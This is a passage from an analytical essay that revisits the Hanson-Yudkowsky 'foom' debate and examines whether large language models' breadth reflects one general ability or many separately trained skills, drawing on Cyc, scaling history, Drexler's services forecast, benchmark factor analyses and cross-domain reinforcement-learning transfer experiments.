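Most of the advance from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came from making an existing design bigger and training it on more text. Yudkowsky could find some support in this, and so could Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher. The two had argued for years about how general AI would arrive, including on a shared blog in late 2008 and in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the 2011 debate, and some later summaries.

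Yudkowsky and Hanson mainly debated whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought this likely and expected it to take weeks or hours, while Hanson thought it possible but improbable. In Haggstrom's (2013) summary, Hanson instead expected engineers to copy human brains into software, making minds cheap to duplicate and transforming the economy. The Jane Street audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson's by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided. No AI has yet done what Yudkowsky described, so that question is still open. But both men also had to explain what makes a mind powerful, and pretrained models are evidence about that.

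### Design against content

Yudkowsky's answer was design, which the two of them called architecture. He had already argued for its importance from the small biological difference between humans and chimpanzees. In 2011 he added that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, so the brain must be less complicated than Windows Vista. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights to build a mind, each about as important as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on reasoning about cause and effect. He thought a machine with the right design could then read the internet and absorb whatever it needed. Yudkowsky suspected that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a person's, though he said he had no real numbers behind this estimate. He expected the first such machine to be better at some things than others.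 It would do arithmetic far faster than people but might be slower at basic research.

Hanson's answer was content, by which he meant the accumulated knowledge and skills of a civilisation, as opposed to the design of the mind that uses them. He compared a mind to New York. Few people would move to a new city in the desert, even one with better roads and subways, because New York's value comes from thousands of details that nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a definite function. Hanson also pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood the key ideas long before almost anyone else, yet his team never became radically more productive than its rivals. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones from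 a large community of builders and users.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about the chimpanzees too. Hanson thought people pulled ahead because language let them pass on what they had learned, so each generation started with more knowledge. He argued that if a group of humans had better-designed brains but lived alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees know some things people don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but that this knowledge doesn't put them ahead in any science. The comparison cannot settle the matter, because chimpanzees lack both brains that can handle language and the knowledge people use language to teach each other.

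Cyc, the project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, is a more concrete case. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb. Eurisko made some improvements to itself and then stopped improving, and Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote that large programs broke down in situations their builders hadn't foreseen and took too much labour to write. They hoped that a large store of common sense would help with both problems. Ten years later, Lenat (1995) believed that Cyc was approaching the point where it could support language understanding and machine learning, and he had very high hopes for the following decade.

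In 2008 Hanson praised Cyc for the "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" of its knowledge. He thought other designs might work better, but that anyone making a serious attempt at AI would want to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky called almost all of it fake knowledge. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. He argued that Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before, while Cyc might still count, but its statements about Paris and France would turn out to be strings of symbols that only a human reader could connect to anything. Hanson objected that the test was unfair, because a person could not converse either if someone replaced every word they heard or spoke with a new random one.

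Yudkowsky's clearest prediction about breadth concerned biology research. He accepted that a program like Deep Blue could beat people at one task in a specialised, inhuman way, but he doubted that a system could achieve humanlike performance in biology research if it could do nothing else. He compared this to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. Research draws on forming new hypotheses, using abstract ideas and planning over long periods, and a machine with those abilities could learn many other jobs. This is the shared-core claim applied to employment, and it can be tested, because a machine that could replace a biologist but could not learn to do anything else would disprove it.

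### The claim of vindication

Soon after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, users found that it could write a small working app from a short description, without specific training for that task. Yudkowsky publicly called this a substantial victory for his model over Hanson's. In a September 2021 conversation with Ngo, he said that Hanson had expected developers to train AI separately for many specific domains, with little carrying over between them, and so hadn't expected something like GPT-3 to exist. Yudkowsky said he had argued against Hanson at the time that the brain has no "Car Design Cortex", and that complex designs would generalise across domains. GPT-3 had a simpler design than he had in mind and generalised more, so he concluded that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own had been.

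Ngo agreed in part. He thought GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's, but also evidence against Yudkowsky's belief that the ability to reason well is closely tied to the pursuit of goals in the world. GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing any goals. Yudkowsky himself described GPT-3 as a mass of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that adding more layers to such a network would not be enough to produce true general intelligence. His doubt that GPT-3 has the kind of generality that matters makes it hard to give him full credit for predicting it.

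In another online discussion, Yudkowsky said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a design needed before it generalised, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. He had once thought an AI would need tricks such as rewriting its own code to reach human level and beyond. Now he could imagine people getting there by making the system bigger. The result surprised both men, although Yudkowsky thought it was a much bigger surprise for Hanson.

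In 2023, a reviewer searched the debate for the prediction Yudkowsky remembered and couldn't find it. Searches for cars and cortexes turned up no argument about a missing car-design cortex. The closest passage was the one about biology research, which contains a prediction that a humanlike system will be broad but not that its design will be simple. Yudkowsky may still have remembered correctly, since the book reprints only some of the blog comments and the two men also talked elsewhere. But the written record supports a weaker claim than the one he made in 2021.

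The record supports his description of Hanson better. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2011 exchange, Hanson said that a human head contains millions of algorithms and that laptops were slowly acquiring more of them. He doubted that a machine could be smart in general without being smart about anything in particular, and pointed out that most employees are useful because they have learned a particular job. Someone who believed this would have expected separate programs for translation, coding and medical questions to improve gradually and perhaps merge. They would not have expected one network to become passable at all three within about a year without training aimed at any of them.

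Hanson kept his position in the main debate after the release of ChatGPT, arguing again in 2023 that a sudden takeover by one self-improving system depended on a long list of unlikely assumptions. That is a reasonable reply about foom, since GPT-3 did not improve itself and its successors came from large, competing companies. But it doesn't explain why such a simple network learned so many different kinds of work.

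### How the other predictions turned out

The 2023 reviewer also scored the rest of the debate by asking in each case whether the outcome would have been more surprising to someone who believed Yudkowsky or to someone who believed Hanson.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc promising? | No, it is hopeless | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or software copies of brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, but only weakly |
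| How much does computing power matter? | Much less than algorithms | A great deal | Hanson |
| Can AI systems easily share knowledge and improvements? | No, their designs differ too much | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Will AI need what people already know? | A good design could rediscover much of it | Yes | Unclear, leaning towards Hanson |
| Will progress take a few big insights or many small ones? | A few big ones | Many small ones | Depends on how one reads them |

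The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead but accepted that a different weighting could produce a draw or a clear win for Hanson. Some readers thought Yudkowsky did better. One reader concluded that if people still can't agree on whether a prediction came true, it may never have been precise enough to count as a prediction. That criticism is fair for the last two rows but much less so for the others.

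Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. By 2023 the company behind it said Cyc contained about 25 million hand-entered statements, but the developers of the leading language models did not need to import them. Hanson had expected machines that could use Cyc's tidy database to arrive well before machines that could use ordinary human writing, and the opposite happened. But he had acknowledged in 2011 that Lenat might have collected the wrong content or put it in the wrong format.

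Language models also help explain the test with random symbols. Each token enters the network as an arbitrary number. If engineers shuffled the numbering before training and used the new numbering consistently, the finished model would be just as capable. Its knowledge comes from the relationships among words across billions of sentences, and shuffling the numbers doesn't change those relationships. Cyc's staff had supplied far fewer of them and had to choose each one by hand. So Yudkowsky was right that people could not put knowledge into a machine in Lenat's way, and Hanson was right that a lack of knowledge had held back early AI programs.

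**Computing power.** In 2011 Hanson wrote that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. Yudkowsky said he didn't think building a mind was a matter of adding more people or computers. In 2012, the neural network AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Neural networks were decades old, but graphics processors let AlexNet's designers train a much larger one in about a week. Over the next eight years, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled roughly every six months.

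GPT-3 gives a sense of how far this was from a desktop computer. Training a network of this kind takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, which for GPT-3 comes to:

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

A good desktop from 2008 could manage perhaps 50 billion operations a second, so it would have needed about 200,000 years.

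Yudkowsky's defenders correctly replied that running a model takes far less computing power than training one. A model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte per weight, takes up 4 gigabytes. That is about the whole memory of a good desktop from 2008, and more than a hundred times the memory of a typical desktop from 1996. Models of that size now do better than GPT-3 on most tests, but they fall well short of the best models and still take enormous computing power to produce.

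Some readers of the review imagined sending researchers in 2008 either a pile of modern AI chips or a paper describing the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. The researchers might have used the chips to work out the design for themselves, or used the paper to make quick progress on the hardware they had, then bought more once they knew what to do with it. Hardware and algorithms go together, but cheap computing power also produces better algorithms, because researchers find good designs partly by trying out many of them.

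Yudkowsky told Ngo that recent results had depended on huge amounts of computing power because researchers' abilities were limited, not because computer science required it. He may be right. His desktop estimate concerned what the best possible program could do, and nobody knows what that program would look like. But his view was a misleading guide to what people would build, and Hanson's was much better.

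Yudkowsky expected AI systems to have trouble sharing what they had learned. At conferences on general AI in 2008, every project seemed to have its own design. He thought that even two AIs with the same design would have thoughts "written in a different language" if each had learned about apples separately. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out with many designs, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on a standard one. By 2023 most leading AI systems were transformers, and an improvement to that design could help with speech, images and text.

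The replies to the review complicated Hanson's win. Engineers can sometimes combine two models by averaging their weights, but this generally works only if both models began as copies of the same partly trained network. They have no comparable way to merge one company's model into another's, and companies often train each new model from scratch. Yudkowsky was close to the truth on this narrower point. But he had also expected that creating a language in which different AIs could exchange facts would take an immense amount of work, and existing human languages turned out to serve this purpose. Developers train small models on text that larger ones have written, and agents built on different companies' models can exchange messages in English.

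Secrecy made less difference than Yudkowsky expected. OpenAI did not publish the size or design of GPT-4 in 2023, but rivals had comparable models within about a year. Hanson had described this pattern in other industries, where employees change jobs, ideas leak, and no firm stays far ahead for long.

**Human knowledge.** In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules and from playing against itself, without studying any human games. Within days it was better than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky considered this strong evidence for his side, because the program had improved by discarding tactics that experts had developed over centuries and taught to children from an early age. Hanson replied that it was only slight evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could make rapid progress without much content.

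Hanson's reply was sound. Go has a few exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise without limit inside a computer. A job is harder to learn that way when its rules are unwritten and mistakes happen in the real world. The evidence from games more complicated than Go was mixed. DeepMind's program for the war game StarCraft II began by imitating recorded human matches. The reviewer counted OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another complex video game, as a second example of learning by imitation, but that program learned by playing against itself. Its engineers still used their knowledge of the game to design its rewards and script some of its choices.

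General models depend on human content far more than either game program did. GPT-3 learned almost entirely from human writing, and its successors used far more of it. Developers work hard to choose the right mixture of web pages, books and computer code. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has since brought back something like AlphaGo Zero's method, but only for models already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. A model that began this reinforcement learning from random weights would make almost no progress.

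Both Yudkowsky and Hanson realised that a machine would have to take in what people know. Yudkowsky imagined researchers building a mind first and then letting it read the internet, while Hanson thought the knowledge would most likely come from brain scans. Pretrained models develop whatever general ability they have while training on text, rather than beforehand. Yudkowsky did foresee that a machine could absorb a civilisation's writing far faster than a person can. But the result is closer to Hanson's view in one respect, because the writing was much more than reference material for a finished mind.

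### One model or many services?

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler offered a different forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He thought the classical theorists had been wrong to picture advanced AI as a single mind. Developers mostly build systems for particular tasks, test them, and replace them with better ones. As AI automated more of this work, developers would produce new services more quickly, including services that helped to develop others. Eventually the collection could do anything a superintelligence could do, although no single service did everything. Drexler did allow for broad knowledge inside a narrow service, since a good translation system needs a lot of knowledge about the world even though it only translates.

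From the outside, the AI products of 2026 look rather like what Drexler forecast. A company can buy one assistant for programmers, another for customer support and a third for summarising legal documents. Each has its own instructions and tools, and usually a task with a clear end. Large jobs often go to a group of agents, one of which divides the work among the others. Some of the tools are true specialists, such as a chess engine or a program that predicts protein structures. AI companies also use their models to write code for the next generation, much as Drexler expected services to help build services.

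But many of these products run on the same general model, or on variants made by giving one pretrained model some extra training. The assistants for programmers and for customers may have identical weights. In a group of agents, the one that plans and the ones that write code are often copies of a single network with different instructions. To create a new service, a developer often only has to write a page of instructions and connect a few tools, because the model can already do most of what the service requires.

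One way to tell the two arrangements apart is to ask a service to do something outside its job. A system that had only learned to write software couldn't explain a blood test, but a coding assistant built on a general model usually can, unless its developer has told it to refuse. Yudkowsky's example of the blue and red cars fits the coding assistant well, because the assistant's narrowness comes from a restriction that someone added and could remove. The distinction also matters in practice, because separately developed services would tend to have different weaknesses, whereas a flaw in one general model can show up in every product built on it.

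Drexler therefore forecast well how companies would divide up and sell AI work, but was less accurate about how they would produce the underlying ability. His forecast may yet prove more accurate. Companies already use smaller, cheaper models for routine jobs, and they could come to rely on many separately trained specialist models if those became cheaper than one model that does everything. As of late 2026, though, the breadth comes mostly from the general model, and the services are different ways of using it.

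Yudkowsky's prediction about biology research hasn't been fully tested, because no AI system can replace a biologist outright. Nobody has built a counterexample either, which would be a machine that does a scientist's whole job and can do nothing else. AlphaFold is superhuman at one part of biology, but it can't read a paper, choose a question or plan an experiment, so it is the kind of specialised tool he allowed for. The AI systems that help with those other parts of research are mostly built on general models, which can also write software and discuss contracts.

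### A few insights, or data and computing power?

The route claim was that a few insights into design would be enough, and that they would matter more than data and computing power. The first part has held up better than the second.

Yudkowsky had guessed that general AI would take about ten insights. Hanson thought that powerful insights into the design of minds were rare, and that most of the value in any technology came from many small improvements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to support Hanson when he described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. One reader of the 2023 review disagreed, and predicted that within two or three years someone would match GPT-4 with simple code and at most two new ideas. The first group to reach a goal often relies on many special fixes that others later find unnecessary.

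Meta tested something close to this in 2024, when it released Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights that performed close to GPT-4 on many tests. Its engineers used an ordinary transformer with small changes. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, some 50 times as many as GPT-3, and attributed most of its improvement over their earlier models to better data and greater scale. So the transformer, next-token prediction, and reinforcement learning to refine the result account for much of the design. But making such a large training run work still took thousands of small engineering improvements, as Hanson would have expected.

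The route claim was wrong on the second part. The short list of ideas produced weak results at the size of GPT-2 and much stronger ones after OpenAI enlarged the model more than a hundredfold. Researchers who had the ideas but lacked the data and computing power could not have built a system with anything like the same range. The belief that scaling up would work was also an insight of sorts, but it concerned the value of data and computing power, which the route claim had understated.

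This verdict concerns the route that people took, and a more efficient one may exist. A child learns to speak, and later learns a profession, from far fewer words than GPT-3 was trained on. The human brain is evidence that some design can do much more with much less text, though people also learn from their senses and from acting in the world. If researchers discover such a design, Yudkowsky could turn out to be right about what is possible, but his view would still have been a poor forecast of how the first widely capable systems would arrive.

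Of the classical theorists, Bostrom came closest to forecasting these models. He was about right on the combination of simple learning rules, plentiful data and fast hardware, though he imagined the input coming from a child's senses and companies mostly used text. A single leading AI chip from 2023 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is within the range he gave in 1998 for human-level AI, and companies run their largest models on several such chips.

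The failure of the route claim doesn't count against the breadth claim, because a system can be broad however its makers built it. It does weaken the case for Yudkowsky's explanation of that breadth. He expected a well-designed mind to find the mental work that different fields have in common. A network trained on text about almost every field might have learned this shared work, or it might have learned each field mostly separately. Its performance across many fields is compatible with both.

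## Is the breadth one ability or many trained side by side?

The shared-core claim is that different domains rest on the same underlying mental work. Some researchers have tested it by checking whether models that do well on one test also do well on others. Others have trained a model in one field and measured how its abilities in other fields changed.

### What the test scores have in common

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single general ability explained this. Psychologists now study such patterns with factor analysis, a method for finding the smallest number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations between tests. Suppose pupils' marks in French, Latin and English rise and fall together, as do their marks in algebra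 and geometry, but pupils who are good at languages are no better than others at mathematics. Two factors would then account for the five sets of marks. If all five rose and fell together, one factor might be enough, and psychologists would call it a general factor.

Principal component analysis is a simpler relative of this method. Its first component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across test-takers, and its second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. With ten tests, the first component would account for about a tenth of the total variance if the scores were uncorrelated, and all of it if they were perfectly correlated. For people, it typically accounts for 40 to 60%, as Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

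The same analysis works on AI models, with benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) as the tests. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the first component accounted for about half the variance in scores. Every benchmark had a positive weight in that component, including those made up of science questions, programming tasks and games. Many models had no score on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may make the scores look more alike than they are.

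The second component was only just larger than random data would produce. Its weights were positive for office work and computer use, and negative for video understanding and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" in the analysis because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI also calculated the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, using the models tested on both. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median across all pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for two from different categories, such as mathematics and programming. A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on a benchmark from another category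 as to its rank on one from the same category.

Because the benchmarks agree so well, Epoch AI can sum up each model in a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explained the method, which they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

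Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ keeps every predicted score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 2, the formula predicts 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

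On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this one number per model explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Ho and colleagues knew that no single number fully describes a model, and some of the prediction errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

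### Two explanations for the same scores

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would both produce a dominant first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers must improve each one separately. The scores still rise together because customers want models with many abilities, so developers work on all of them.

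A correlation can't show whether the breadth is one ability or many trained side by side. In an example with invented numbers, a company releases four models in succession and tests each on programming and law.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming score | 23 | 37 | 57 | 83 |
| Law score | 21 | 37 | 63 | 79 |
| Common trend | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Programming minus trend | +3 | −3 | −3 | +3 |
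| Law minus trend | +1 | −3 | +3 | −1 |

The correlation $r$ between the two sets of scores is 0.99. With two tests, scaled so that they vary equally, the first component accounts for $(1+r)/2$ of the variance, which here is over 99%. But all of the agreement comes from the 20 points that both skills gain with each generation. Multiplying each programming remainder by the law remainder below it gives 3, 9, −9 and −3, which add up to zero, so the remainders are uncorrelated. A model that is unusually good at programming for its generation is no more likely than the others to be unusually good at law.

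These numbers easily fit the contingent world, since the company may have paid each time for training that raised both the programming and law scores by 20 points. They also fit the deep world, where one ability may have risen steadily, with a little chance variation in each test score. Subtracting the trend doesn't settle the matter, because if there is a single ability, the subtraction removes its rise.

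Krakauer did the same subtraction with real scores from 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. After he removed the straight-line trend in each benchmark by release date, it still accounted for 77%, and all the correlations between benchmarks remained positive. So the improvement in newer models explains only part of the agreement here, although it explained all of it in the invented example.

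However, models released in the same month also differ in size and in how much their makers spent on training them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, analysed results from a public leaderboard of open models. Ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor that seemed mostly to reflect model size. When Kearns modelled size separately, the dominant factor disappeared and the statistical model fitted the scores better. A larger network has more room for every skill, whether its skills are shared or separate, so size can raise all the scores together without there being a single underlying ability.

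Epoch AI considered the Claudiness component slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents without its models also becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training exercises for particular industries, which would make little sense if any improvement carried over to everything else. But these exercises might also improve skills outside their intended industry, so the spending alone doesn't prove that the skills are separate.

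Yudkowsky's claim lies between the two worlds, because fields can share some mental work without being a single skill. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed something similar in 1916 as an alternative to Spearman's general ability. He argued that each test draws on a sample from a large pool of small skills, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 independent skills of equal importance and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will then share about 36 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, even though no skill is needed for every test. If models are like this, training for one test should improve performance on another to the extent that the two use the same skills.

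### One factor or three?

Researchers who have applied psychology's methods to language models disagree on how many factors explain the models' test scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one strong general factor, but a statistical model with only that factor fitted their data poorly, and they had to add a weaker one for a group of related tests. According to Krakauer, they concluded that the scores reflected achievement more than intelligence, because the scores were closer to what people gain from learning than to the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*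 (2026) also reports a single factor, from scores on ten popular benchmarks.

| Study | Data | Variance held by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% |
| Krakauer, trend removed | The same 19 models and 5 tests | 77% |

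The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods as well as different tests. The ADeLe Team, which develops a rival way of measuring AI abilities, blames the disagreement over the number of factors on two problems. The first is that AI researchers use whatever benchmarks are available, many of them about reasoning and mathematics, whereas psychologists spent decades assembling a varied set of tests. The second is that the population of models keeps changing, and a new generation can have different strengths from the last, while the structure of human abilities is stable from one decade to the next.

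Krakauer found signs of such a change. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release reasoning models, it explained only 64%. Different companies' models may have started to specialise, but Krakauer acknowledged that four models were too few to confirm a second factor.

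The ADeLe Team also pointed out that factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model in the sample has. All leading models can write grammatical English and keep track of the subject of a paragraph. Because they hardly differ in these abilities, the abilities explain almost none of the differences in their scores. Yudkowsky's warning about pigeons applies here too, since a factor that separates individuals need not be what they all have in common. Neither a strong general factor nor a weak one would show whether the models' skills share a core.

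A general factor also doesn't make a model equally good at everything, because correlations ignore the average score on each test. If three models scored 90, 92 and 94 in law and 10, 12 and 14 on puzzles, the correlation would be perfect, yet all three would be good at law and bad at puzzles. The ADeLe Team called it inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their performance is uneven. That goes too far, because a single ability could raise every score and still leave some tests much harder for models than others.

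The team's own method rates each question on 18 scales that experts defined in advance, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, rather than looking for factors. It then works out how demanding a question each model can handle on each scale. The resulting profile helps predict which questions a model will get right on an unfamiliar benchmark. Given one question that the model answers correctly and one that it doesn't, the method gives the first a higher predicted chance of success about 80% of the time. These predictions can help someone decide where to use a model, but they don't show whether training a model to do better on one scale would also improve it on the others.

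### Training in one field and testing in others

Researchers can answer that question more directly by training a pretrained model further in one field and comparing its scores in other fields before and after. Most of the recent experiments use reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba. They trained separate copies on mathematics, science, logic and a varied set of puzzles, using 5,000 problems for each. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table shows the change in the percentage of correct answers.

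| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every kind of training helped with mathematics, and training on knights-and-knaves puzzles helped almost as much as training on mathematics problems. The puzzles are very unlikely to have taught the model algebra. Yang and colleagues suggested that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that practice at reasoning towards a checkable answer helped it use that knowledge. Other researchers have improved the mathematics scores of similar models by giving rewards at random. The mathematics column is therefore weak evidence that training in one field improves ability in another.

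Part of the gain in science may come simply from the model learning to give its answers in the required format. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so random guessing would get 25% right. The model started at about 10% and reached only 20% after training on mathematics. A model that does worse than chance is probably getting the format wrong, and training of any kind can fix that without improving its knowledge of science.

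Logic and puzzles depended much more on training in the same field. The copy trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles ended with 98% correct, while the others ended between 26% and 33%. Training in a second field could also undo earlier progress. One copy trained on science fell from 38% to 25% on the science test after it was then trained on mathematics. Training on mathematics, science and logic together mostly avoided this. The logic score was 95%, compared with 88% for logic alone in the same set of experiments, though the mathematics score was slightly lower.

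An earlier experiment by Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), reported in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, had a similar result with larger models, of 7 and 32 billion weights. They trained copies on 3,000 problems from each of six fields. Training in other fields improved the models at mathematics, programming and science. At logic, questions about tables, and predicting what a program will do, the models improved mainly when trained on the same kind of problem. Cheng, Hao and colleagues thought that the first three improved easily because the models had seen so much of them in pretraining. Even in those three fields, training in other fields helped less on the harder tests than on the easier ones.

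The clearest failure involved zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues such as "the tea drinker lives next to the red house" to work out who lives where. Two 32-billion-weight models that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics scored about 1% on these puzzles, even with credit for partly correct answers. A copy of the same pretrained model scored 45% after Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained it on all six fields. People solve both mathematics problems and zebra puzzles by careful deduction, so if a strong version of the shared-core claim were true, the mathematics models should have done better. Some of their answers may have been in the wrong format, but that would also be a failure to adapt.

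Training on all six fields at once worked about as well for each field as training on that field alone, and sometimes better. At least with six fields and models of this size, a developer can therefore teach one network many skills side by side without much interference, which the contingent world depends on.

### The method and the starting model

The type of training also affects how much carries over to other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. Reinforcement learning raised the score on a programming test from 30% to 41% and on a science test from 43% to 58%. Fine-tuning on a larger model's detailed solutions raised the science score almost as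 much, to 56%, but lowered the programming score to 22%. It also lowered the score for following exact instructions from 69% to 42%, while reinforcement learning left that score almost unchanged.

Huan and colleagues found the same difference among more than 20 models that other groups had trained for reasoning. Most of those models did not carry their gains in mathematics over to other fields, and the ones trained with reinforcement learning did best. In the copies, reinforcement learning changed the network's internal activity and choice of words less than imitation did. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be skills the model already had and did not lose, because a method that changes the model less also damages its other skills less.

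Even reinforcement learning doesn't transfer reliably. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. The table gives some of the scores before and after training.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2025) | 14.0 → 25.2 | 17.4 → 21.8 |
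| Contest programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. On eight of the tests, one model improved and the other got worse. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Gemma gained less in mathematics and had already been trained as an assistant. But if mathematics training improved one general ability, it should not have made each model worse at so many other tests.

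The largest gains are also the least convincing. Qwen's score for questions about a passage rose from 12 to 54, but GPT-2, a far weaker model, had scored 55 on the same test in 2019. Qwen could almost certainly understand the passages all along and learned to give short answers in the format the test requires. The planning gains may be inflated in a similar way. Huan and colleagues reported that mathematics training raised Qwen's score on ACPBench from 11% to 65%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested the same pretrained model on the same benchmark, but measured a starting score of 54% and a gain of only 12 points. The final scores were nearly the same, so most of the difference in gains probably comes from how the two teams prompted or marked the model before further training.

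To explain the mixture of gains and losses, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions before and after training. They found a change in the strategies it used most often. Across repeated attempts at the same question, it used an average of 2.7 different strategies, down from 3.2. In one programming problem, the original model compared every possible pair of positions in all 16 of its attempts, while the trained model used a faster search method in 11 of its 16.

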